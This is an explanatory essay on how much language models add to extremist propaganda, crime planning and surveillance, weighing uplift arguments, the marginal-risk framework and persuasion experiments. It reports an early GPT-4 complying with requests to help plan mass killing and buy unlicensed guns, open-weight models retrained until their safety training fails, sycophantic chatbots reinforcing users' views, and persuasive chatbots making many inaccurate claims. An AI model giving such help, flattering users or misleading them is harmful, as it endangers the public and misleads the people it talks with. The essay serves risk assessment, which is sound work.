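# How much language models add to extremist propaganda, crime planning and surveillance: the arguments and the evidence

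## The three claims and how added help is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and then writes new text in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to draft letters, look things up, write software and summarize documents. Since 2019, researchers and AI companies have worried that the same abilities would also help people who mean harm. Three uses come up repeatedly: writing extremist propaganda, planning crimes, and piecing together information about people against their wishes.

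Extremist propaganda, crime planning and surveillance are all older than language models. A single example of a model helping a propagandist or a stalker therefore proves little, since that person might have managed just as well without it. The argument depends on what researchers call uplift, the difference between what a person can achieve with a model and what the same person could achieve with the other tools available. The baseline for this comparison includes search engines, books, forums and human helpers, and it varies a great deal from one user to another.

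### Three claims, and who the user is

The claim about propaganda is that models reduce the labor of producing extremist material, or make it more persuasive. A group that halves its writing time has gained something even if the new leaflets convert nobody. Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, made the claim about labor: a propagandist can automate the writing of convincing and misleading text that people would otherwise have to write. How much this helps depends on whose labor it replaces. A state agency or an organized movement already has writers, translators and an archive of old material, so it would mostly save wages and time. A lone sympathizer may write badly, but he can already repost other people's work for free, so a model helps him only if it improves on that.

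The claim about crime is that models make planning easier because they find and explain information and comment on a plan. An organized group can ask its experienced members, but a lone attacker has only a search engine and whatever circulates online, and usually no colleague he can safely consult. On fraud, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that sending scam emails in bulk already costs very little, so a model can hardly make it cheaper. But a model could make each message more personal and keep the conversation going after a victim replies, the stage at which a person took over from software in most scams at the time.

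The third claim is that models make it easy to gather scattered personal data into a profile. Without a model, a stalker can still search patiently with an ordinary search engine. A fraudster may want only enough detail to sound like a relative, but about thousands of people. A state has analysts, databases and the legal power to demand records. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, notes that mass surveillance historically required extensive manual effort. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that sifting such data had once taken millions of human analysts, and that AI was already taking over the work in 2021. So the fair comparison for a state today is with surveillance that software has partly automated, because a comparison with manual surveillance would overstate what newer models add.

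### Where the claims came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but declined to publish the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and spam. It did not list terrorism or profiling. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

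Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute also took up the question in 2019, and found that they could train GPT-2 to produce convincing extremist manifestos. OpenAI's paper on the next model, GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown and colleagues, had argued that many harmful activities depend on people who can write well enough, and that models could lower this barrier. When the Middlebury researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) that the barrier was already much lower. GPT-2 had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to produce the manifestos, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the request. They did not test the text on readers, and called for a survey to find out whether people would believe it.

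Weidinger and colleagues widened the list in 2021 to fraud, malicious code and surveillance. They labeled each of these an "anticipated" risk, unlike the "observed" risks elsewhere in their report, and said its likelihood needed further analysis. In March 2023, all three claims appeared together in the system card (a published account of a model's risks and safeguards) in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Testers had gotten an early version of GPT-4 to produce content useful for planning attacks. OpenAI also judged that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, and that someone might use it with outside data to try to identify private individuals.

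### From what a model contains to what happens in the world

People who argue about these risks often conflate four questions: whether the model contains the information, whether it supplies the information when asked, whether the answer helps the person who asked, and whether that help changes anything in the world. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next, and the GPT-4 system card shows where the answers differ.

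OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal protections, with the version it launched. The early version answered requests for help with mass killing, money laundering and buying unlicensed guns, while the launch version turned down the same requests. The main change was the addition of what OpenAI calls mitigations and most researchers call safeguards, which are training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In such tests, a refusal is when a model declines a request, and compliance is when it supplies what a harmful request asked for. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but the model may still have the information. Even with safeguards, the launch version wrote a thinly disguised antisemitic sentence in one of OpenAI's published examples, and OpenAI described its protections as limited and in some cases brittle.

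Users have far more control over the safeguards of an open-weight model. Such a model is a published file that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and its developer cannot recall it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, noted that users can retrain such a model until its safety training no longer holds, and that by default the developer cannot see how they use it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The estimate covers hacking and may not hold for propaganda or profiling. If the gap is roughly the same there, a closed model's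 refusal withholds an ability for only months before someone publishes an open-weight model that has it.

Testing whether a model's answer helps means studying the people who use it. OpenAI had outside experts put a set of questions about unconventional weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. The research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. This is a rough measurement of uplift. GPT-4's answers were often vague or wrong while sounding convincing, and experts are better placed to notice this than many would-be attackers. A human uplift trial is a stricter test, which randomly assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their results.

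Even a large saving of time may not lead to more harm. OpenAI stated that its testers had not set out to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to build such weapons, and that information is only one ingredient, alongside materials and equipment that are hard to get. If someone saves an afternoon of reading but cannot get the materials, the model has helped them without causing extra damage. The common reply that "it's all on the internet anyway" is about the previous question, whether the model adds much to what people can already find. Counting a model's refusals can't show whether that reply is right.

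### The arithmetic of added harm

Brown and colleagues borrowed from security work the idea that risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Adding a baseline turns this into a subtraction:

added harm = (attempts with models × success rate × harm per success) − (attempts without models × success rate × harm per success)

Each bracket has its own success rate and its own harm per success. "With models" covers everyone in a world where models exist, including criminals who never use a chatbot and police who do. A case file in which a plotter used a chatbot to find something they would otherwise have found with a search engine therefore adds to a tally of AI-assisted crimes but not to the difference between the brackets.

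The figures below are invented, and they assume that every success does the same amount of harm.

| Invented scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No models | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | |
| Models help offenders | 1,100 | 3% | 33 | +13 |
| Models help offenders, but chat logs help police | 1,100 | 1.5% | 16.5 (about 17) | −3.5 |

In the second row, ten of the 13 extra successes come from the higher success rate among the original 1,000 attempts, two come from the 100 new attempts at the old rate, and one comes from the two changes combined. In the third row, more people try but fewer succeed, because some of them typed their plans into a commercial service that keeps records. With 1,100 attempts, the break-even success rate is about 1.8%, and at any lower rate the models have reduced the number of successes. But if each success in the third row did about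 21% more harm than before, total harm would return to its original level. The third row also depends on which kind of model offenders choose, because an offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no chat log with any company.

Nobody has good figures for all the terms. Human uplift trials give evidence about the success rate for the tasks they test, and arrest records give evidence about the number of attempts, though only those the police discovered. For propaganda, it is unclear what to count, because an attempt might be a post or a whole campaign, and a success might be a recruit, a donation or an attack years later. The formula also leaves out harm from failed attempts, such as the fear that follows a foiled plot. It is still useful because anyone who applies it to the claim that models "help terrorists" has to specify which number goes up, and from what level.

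### The marginal-risk framework

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues, 25 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, turned this way of thinking into a procedure. They use the term "marginal risk" for the extra expected harm from a technology beyond the baseline. They wrote about open-weight models and adapted their six steps from threat modeling in computer security. One of their two worked cases was fake sexual imagery of real people made without their consent.

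1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have, because a lone hacker and a government work differently. In the imagery case the offenders are mostly individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Offenders had long used Photoshop for this, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
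3. Establish the existing defenses. Social media platforms could remove such images, and a nonprofit coordinated takedowns across them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, people without any skill could then use the result, and real victims had already come forward.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the new risk. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, so withdrawing them is not feasible. Acting against versions built for abuse, and against the distribution of the images, is.
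6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Here the authors assumed that offenders would go on misusing models already published, whatever safeguards later ones had.

They concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. They reached the opposite conclusion about their other case, the automated search for software flaws, because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. They were writing in early 2024 and expected such risks to change as models and defenses did.

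Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons. Six of the seven were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues said this did not necessarily make the studies flawed, but that the studies alone did not show that open models had increased the risk to society. The gaps also do not prove that the added risk is small. None of the seven studies dealt with profiling individuals.

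*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), a study of how generative AI affects the way people find information, notes that the framework defines the steps toward an assessment but sets no exact criteria for one. Two analysts could complete all six steps and still disagree about how much evidence the fourth requires. The framework's creators also acknowledge that it cannot weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks and does not address dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

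Choosing the baseline is harder. Kapoor and colleagues allow the status quo, older technology or a closed version of the same model. OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with existing models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss toward dangerous abilities and then tested it against those models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly better in biology than other open-weight models, so they judged the net new harm from releasing it to be limited. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that this baseline keeps moving and that the measures are internal, with no outside oversight. The objection is a good one because small increases compound. If each of ten releases is 3% more dangerous than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own step small, but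 the tenth model is 34% more dangerous than the starting point. Comparing what a person can do with a model and without one avoids this problem, because that baseline does not rise with each release.

Many developers do not even choose a baseline. The RAND study *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all of the core practices, and most met none.

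In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who helped write the framework, say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want protections beyond training models to behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, meaning society's capacity to cope with misuse, the most neglected part of the defense, and want it to be central. This position gives the most weight to the fifth of the framework's six steps, because if capable models will be available whatever any one developer decides, how much a particular release adds matters less than how well its likely targets can defend themselves.

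## Why cheaper help might matter, and why it might not

People who expect language models to help extremists, criminals and snoopers a great deal usually have several mechanisms in mind, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, propaganda needs an audience, so a leaflet may have no effect even if a model makes it effortless to write, but a plotter can use a model's good advice without reaching anyone else.

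### Leaflets, translators and recruiters

The most obvious way language models could help extremists is by making propaganda cheaper to produce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that extremist groups once needed printing presses, secret distribution networks, translators and their own media staff. AI tools now do much of the writing, design and translation for almost nothing. Reaching readers used to be a separate obstacle. *The Age of Selfie Jihad*, an account of how media technology has changed terrorism, describes a period when editors and officials decided what made the news. As late as the mid-1990s, Algerian militants' propaganda in Britain consisted mostly of audio cassettes. Social media removed much of that obstacle long before chatbots arrived, so models are making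 propaganda cheaper to produce when distributing it is already nearly free.

Skilled labor may have been scarcest in translation. Kenneth Yeo Yaoren's *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026), written for the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives the example of Aman Abdurrahman, who founded an Indonesian group loyal to the Islamic State. Aman made his name in the early 2010s by translating jihadist works from Arabic while in prison. His translations persuaded many Indonesian radicals to join, and years later they inspired a man who attacked a Malaysian police station. Yeo argues that groups no longer have to wait for someone like Aman. But the example also shows how much groups could already do without language models, because one prisoner supplied readers in several countries, and a text needs translating only once. Translation software also existed before chatbots. A model should therefore add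 most in languages that no volunteer covers, and for news that goes stale within a day.

Models can also tailor a message to its reader, which human recruiters have always done, but slowly. Yeo describes Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who moved to Syria and became one of the Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016. He won trust by chatting informally with sympathizers on Facebook and Telegram. Software could keep up thousands of these conversations at once, far more than one person can. Yeo found no evidence, though, that any organized group was using chatbots to radicalize people. Byman and Subrahmanian note that people have often entered extremist movements through friends, family and religious communities, and these relationships are harder to replace than written propaganda.

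### Coaching, encouragement and secrecy

The argument about planning depends less on volume. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, contends that lack of ability has held back would-be mass attackers more than lack of motive. Manuals have circulated for decades, but they can't explain why a particular reader's attempt failed. With a model, he can discuss the failure, get a suggested cause, and keep asking questions for as long as he likes. The help can also start from his own circumstances, whereas a manual is written for a general reader. Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, and so has a commercial interest in the danger being real, but that interest doesn't change the difference between a manual and interactive help.

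Klempner also proposes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles. If that were exact, the number who persist would be inversely proportional to the effort, and a model that saved them a fifth of the work would leave 25% more of them still trying (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Klempner offers no data for this rule, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate. It is still plausible that a model would lead more people to persist, since frustration makes people quit and patient help reduces it.

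Chatbots also tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with users and reinforcing the views they already hold. This could matter for people who have nobody else to talk to, and Klempner cites a study of lone actors from 1990 to 2012 in which 52.9% were socially isolated. In the cases Yeo reviews, the chatbot strengthened beliefs the person already held but was not the main source of those beliefs. Isolation is also a poor predictor of terrorism, because most isolated people never become terrorists.

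The last of these mechanisms is the absence of an accomplice, who might lose his nerve, argue against the plan or go to the police. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), draw on a trade-off described in Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorists' Dilemma*. Plotters must communicate to get anything done, but the police can intercept their messages. The Islamic State has used "virtual planners", members who coach attackers over the internet. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots may increasingly take over that role, so that attackers would not have to talk to a human who might be under surveillance.

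Whether a plotter gains any secrecy by using a chatbot depends on which one he uses. A company that runs a commercial chatbot keeps records and can act on them. Broekaert and Clarke report that in April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a feature for OpenAI that would offer human and chatbot support to users who show signs of radicalization. If he confides in a commercial chatbot, it may object to his plans and the company may report him. He avoids these risks only if he runs a model privately.

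### Privacy that depended on hard work

Lawyers worked out the argument about surveillance before language models existed. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a man's compiled criminal record, even though many of the entries in such a record are public in courthouses and police stations around the country. Scattered entries have what the Court called "practical obscurity", meaning that hardly anyone will do the work of looking them up, even though anyone may.

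*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of tracking a suspect. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been practical, since following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles. He gave no figures, so the paper bases its estimates on FBI agents' pay and tracking companies' fees.

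| Way of following a suspect for 28 days | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location data from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. Tracking a suspect with a beeper doesn't meet that threshold, because it costs only about 60% less than following them with five cars. GPS tracking does, because it costs less than a two-hundredth as much as using a beeper. Bankston and Soltani admitted that ten was a somewhat arbitrary choice, but they wanted a line that judges could apply.

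Their figures cover the cost of collecting data but not the cost of reading it, which is the part language models affect. The magazine The Argument observed that governments had been able to collect far more than they could interpret, and that AI removes this limit. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He also noted that the US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the same worry about intelligence agencies.

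A state with purchased data and too few analysts has the most to gain from language models, because it could profile people who never justified hours of an analyst's time. A stalker with a single target saves only hours that he might have spent anyway. Both also have to deal with errors. An agency that checks a million generated profiles by hand replaces the work of compiling them with the work of checking them, and if it doesn't check them, the mistakes harm innocent people.

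### Efficiency without transformation

Skeptics among terrorism researchers accept that models save labor but doubt that this changes much. Some borrow the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is what a thing allows a particular user to do. A chair, for example, lets an adult sit and a toddler climb. On this view, a list of a model's abilities does not show what a terrorist gets from it, so these skeptics look at capability (what the tool does for him), availability (how easily he can get and use it) and effect (what he achieves with it).

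Models do well on availability, since anyone with an internet connection can use one cheaply, though connections are rare in some of the places where terrorist groups are strongest. On capability, the skeptics find that models speed up writing and research, which terrorists could already do, and that models' confident mistakes offset part of the gain. They find the case for large uplift weakest on effect, because people resist persuasion, ignore most of what they see and filter the rest through their beliefs and their friends. A jihadist group whose authority rests on scripture and scholars may even lose standing if its followers learn that a machine wrote the sermon. The skeptics conclude that models have made terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do.

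Byman and Subrahmanian reach a similar view by looking at how terrorist groups behave. These groups are often conservative about technology because a failed experiment can expose the network or kill its members, and existing methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Many plots collapse through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a model cannot remove those causes. Byman and Subrahmanian expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", which they say still matters where lone attackers are already a serious threat.

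Broekaert and Clarke describe extremists' adoption of new technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, refinement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and then a contest with the authorities. They object to the common picture of extremists as quick, skilled adopters who always outpace a slow state. They forecast that AI will make the worst cases more severe, but the likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning, only moderately more severe. They also warn that small efficiencies can add up. If they are right about the phases, the clumsiness of early experiments with AI is weak evidence about where those experiments will lead.

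The skeptics' best argument about propaganda rests on a point the economist Herbert Simon made in 1971, that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Suppose a reader looks at 100 posts a day, chosen at random from the 1,000 available, and 10 of the 1,000 come from an extremist group. On average, he sees one of the group's posts. If only the group uses a model to write ten times as much, it has 100 of the 1,090 posts available, and he sees about nine of them. If everyone else also writes ten times as much, the group has 100 of 10,000 posts, and he again sees one on average.

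Cheaper production is by itself weak evidence that a group's propaganda will reach more people, because its rivals, its opponents and advertisers can also produce material more cheaply. This argument is weaker for sympathizers who go looking for material and for private conversations, which don't compete for space in a feed. A terrorist group also doesn't need a mass audience. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda had brought the Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits, but they note that even a handful of new supporters could have lethal consequences.

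### What a manual cannot teach

Skeptics who doubt that language models help much with planning crimes point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a thing and can hardly write down. The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months interviewing militants and officials in Britain and Spain for the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). He distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that can be set out in steps, from *métis*, the knack that comes from practice and varies from place to place. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were well educated but lacked the practical skill of the petty criminals who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier.

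A companion article, *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010), argued that websites spread techne well and métis badly, which may be one reason why al-Qaeda had made so little use of online training. Acquiring métis is also dangerous for plotters, because neighbors and police may notice them practicing. Broekaert and Clarke describe how an organization can lose the skill. The Islamic State's car bombs grew steadily more lethal through trial and error, but their quality fell toward the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers who built them had died.

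Kenney was comparing documents with experience, and a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. In one of his examples, two of the men originally meant to fly planes on September 11 were veterans of Bosnia and the Afghan camps, but they struggled to rent an apartment in California and learn English, let alone finish pilot training. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years. Kenney counts this everyday competence as métis, yet chatbots are good at drafting letters, translating and explaining how an unfamiliar country works, and millions of ordinary people use them for this. They help much less with manual skill or nerve under pressure. They also depend on what the user tells them, and a beginner often can't tell which detail of his failure matters. The need for tacit knowledge therefore still limits what people can do with a chatbot's help, but less than it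 limited what they could do with a manual.

### Earlier alarms

Officials and experts have predicted before that a new technology would transform terrorism. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet within hours, and many other manuals followed. In 1996 Congress asked for a study, which the US Department of Justice (1997) delivered the following April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the department concluded that such manuals were readily available, online and elsewhere, and that criminals had used them and would continue to. Congress eventually banned teaching bomb-making when the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the learner does. Those who raised the alarm were right that offenders would use the material, but offenders could also find it in bookstores, so its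 use did not show how many crimes the internet had added.

The fear of weapons of mass destruction after September 11 has held up worse. It helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, but terrorists' chemical weapons since then have been crude and have killed few people. The most ambitious attempt came earlier, in 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and trained scientists, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. Predictions of cyberterrorism have also held up poorly so far. In 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State's hackers mostly defaced websites and stole data. Yeo quotes a 2017 finding that no terrorist cyberattack was known to have caused physical destruction, and considers it still largely valid. *'Terrorist' Use of the Internet* (2016) called even the internet's supposed role in recruiting for armed groups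 overblown.

Skeptics cite this record to discount the present alarm, but it also includes a threat that many analysts wrongly dismissed. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many colleagues brushed aside early concerns about drones because they imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military models. The Islamic State adapted small drones instead. It also used commercial social media better than most governments did, as Byman and Subrahmanian point out. The predictions that came true concerned consumer products that anybody could buy, a category that includes chatbots, while most of the failed ones concerned technology that demanded rare skills. Serious cyberterrorism has been lacking partly because it required expertise, so a tool that supplies expertise could make the old record a poor guide.

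### "The information is already online"

This objection is strong when a person needs a fact. If a search engine would have found the same paragraph in ten minutes, the model has saved only ten minutes. The objection is much weaker for coaching, because a search engine can't look at a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong. People on a forum can, so some coaching is available without a model, but a plotter who describes his plans there may be telling an informant. For a lone attacker, the alternative to a chatbot is therefore often no coach at all.

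Some counterterrorism practitioners accept most of the skeptics' reasoning but think it underestimates the danger. They say the skeptics assume that a single decisive disclosure makes a harmless person capable of harm. A long exchange may instead influence a lone person who is radicalizing in many small ways, by correcting a mistake, removing a doubt, or making him feel that somebody takes him seriously.

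Small improvements at many steps of a plot can add up, but they matter much less if the model can't help with the hardest step. Suppose a plot has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The whole plot succeeds about 11% of the time. Raising each chance to 85% nearly doubles that, to about 20%. Now suppose that one of the ten steps, perhaps getting hold of a controlled material, succeeds only 5% of the time and the model can't help with it. The same improvements to the other nine steps raise the plot's chance of success from about 0.7% to 1.2%. That is still a large relative gain, but it adds very few successful plots.

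The sum assumes that the steps are independent and that every nudge is toward an attack. A chatbot that keeps refusing and suggesting that the user seek help nudges the user away from one. So the argument about accumulation is strongest for simple attacks with no very hard step, and for models that don't discourage the user.

The same practitioners also use the skeptics' history of technology to argue against them. Broekaert and Clarke summarize the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's list of what violent extremists look for in a technology: it is easy to get, fairly cheap, portable, concealable, simple to use and sold off the shelf. An open-weight model without safeguards, running on a private computer, fits most of that list, and no company keeps its logs or can cut off access. If terrorists prefer cheap and available tools, that is a reason to worry about such a model.

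This is the best reply to the skeptics so far, but the claim that these models are "simple to use" is doubtful. The most capable open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, and renting that power involves an outside company again. Klempner argues that the effort of switching to a private model would discourage many plotters. Broekaert and Clarke answer that extremists can make do with weaker models for many tasks. That is surely true of translating a leaflet, but much less certain for diagnosing a beginner's mistakes. The people who most need coaching may also be the least able to set up a model that can provide it, though this problem will shrink as smaller models improve.

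### What would count against each mechanism

Each of these claims implies something that researchers could, in principle, look for and fail to find. The last two rows are about the limits the skeptics rely on.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper writing helps propagandists | Groups publish much more, but views, donations and recruits stay level |
| Machine translation widens their reach | Texts in newly covered languages find few readers |
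| Tailored messages recruit better | Readers respond no more to tailored messages than to generic ones |
| Coaching makes beginners capable | Beginners with a model do no better at practical tasks than beginners with a search engine |
| Chatbots strengthen a user's commitment | People who air grievances to a chatbot grow no more committed than similar people who don't |
| Replacing an accomplice keeps plots secret | Chat records expose plotters as often as nervous friends did |
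| Models remove practical obscurity | Checking a model's profiles takes as long as compiling them by hand |
| Tacit knowledge limits what a model can add | Beginners coached by a model do nearly as well at practical tasks as those with a human teacher |
| Scarce attention limits propaganda | Recruitment rises with a group's output even while everyone else is publishing more |

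## Experiments on changing minds and prompting action

In the last two years, researchers have tested whether conversations with language models change people's minds, in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. Nearly all of these experiments concern ordinary politics, such as taxes, immigration and elections. They are still relevant to whether a chatbot could do part of a recruiter's job, because they measure whether people's opinions change, not just what a model can write.

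### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Researchers pay people to take an online survey and rate how much they agree with a statement. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to chat with a model instructed to argue for or against the statement. The rest, the control group, chat about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, or don't chat at all. Afterward everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation. Comparing only the ratings before and after the chat would be weaker evidence, because people often answer a little differently the second time anyway.

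Some researchers report effects in percentage points, either on a scale from 0 to 100 or as a change in the share of people who support something. Others use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.36 SD means the average answer moved by a little over a third of that spread.

To measure uplift, an experiment has to compare a model with what a propagandist already has without one, such as leaflets, videos and human recruiters. Only a few experiments include anything like these. A control group only shows what people think when nobody tries to persuade them.

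### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest project is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion by 9.4 points toward the position the model argued for. The project's closest comparison of a chatbot with a leaflet was between talking to a model and reading a 200-word message it had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

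Hackenburg and colleagues also examined what made the models persuasive. Bigger models were more persuasive, but ten times the computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, which is the training a model gets after it has learned from general text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This method raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%.

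The small model's result is the most relevant to extremists, because they could run a model of that size privately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such methods could help people promote radical political or religious ideologies. But building the selector took tens of thousands of earlier conversations with paid participants, which a small group would struggle to collect.

Personal data added little to the models' persuasiveness. The researchers gave some models each participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others with nine further facts such as age and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Other experiments on tailoring have had mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile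 were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which neither customized messages nor long conversations were more persuasive than a single basic argument.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as personalization. A chatbot in conversation already responds to what the person says, so giving it a file of facts about them may add little. These results weaken the fear that a propagandist with a database could find the perfect message for each person. They are weaker evidence about recruiters such as Wanndy, who won trust by chatting with sympathizers over a long period, because a nine-minute conversation with a stranger doesn't reproduce that process.

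The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The most effective instruction told a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o given this instruction made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 30% of its claims inaccurately. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

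### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Comparing language models with existing propaganda requires testing them against persuasion by people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments, on immigration and the minimum wage. In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video instead of talking to a chatbot. In the video, a person argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

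That was the only direct comparison. A technical fault turned the minimum-wage video into a blank page, so Chen and colleagues borrowed an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. By this comparison, the advertisement moved opinion by 5.9 points and the chatbots by 13.6. The second experiment did not compare the chatbots with human-made material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion most, by 18.7 points, and Grok 4 least, by 11.8. The instruction to use facts, which had worked well for Hackenburg and colleagues, gave no overall advantage. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so a propagandist can't assume that a technique that works with one model will work with another.

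The comparison also favored the chatbots because they had much more of each participant's time. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven turns. Outside a survey, people see advertisements without asking for them, but they have to be willing to talk to a chatbot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The video's 13.5-point effect was on support for a policy, which is a different outcome, but the gap suggests that paid surveys overstate the effects of every kind of persuasion.

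Chen, Kalla and colleagues had already compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), and found the two about equally persuasive. They estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but judged that traditional methods could still reach more people, according to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). An extremist group would find it even harder to reach people with a chatbot, since few would knowingly start a conversation with it, and those who did would probably be sympathetic already.

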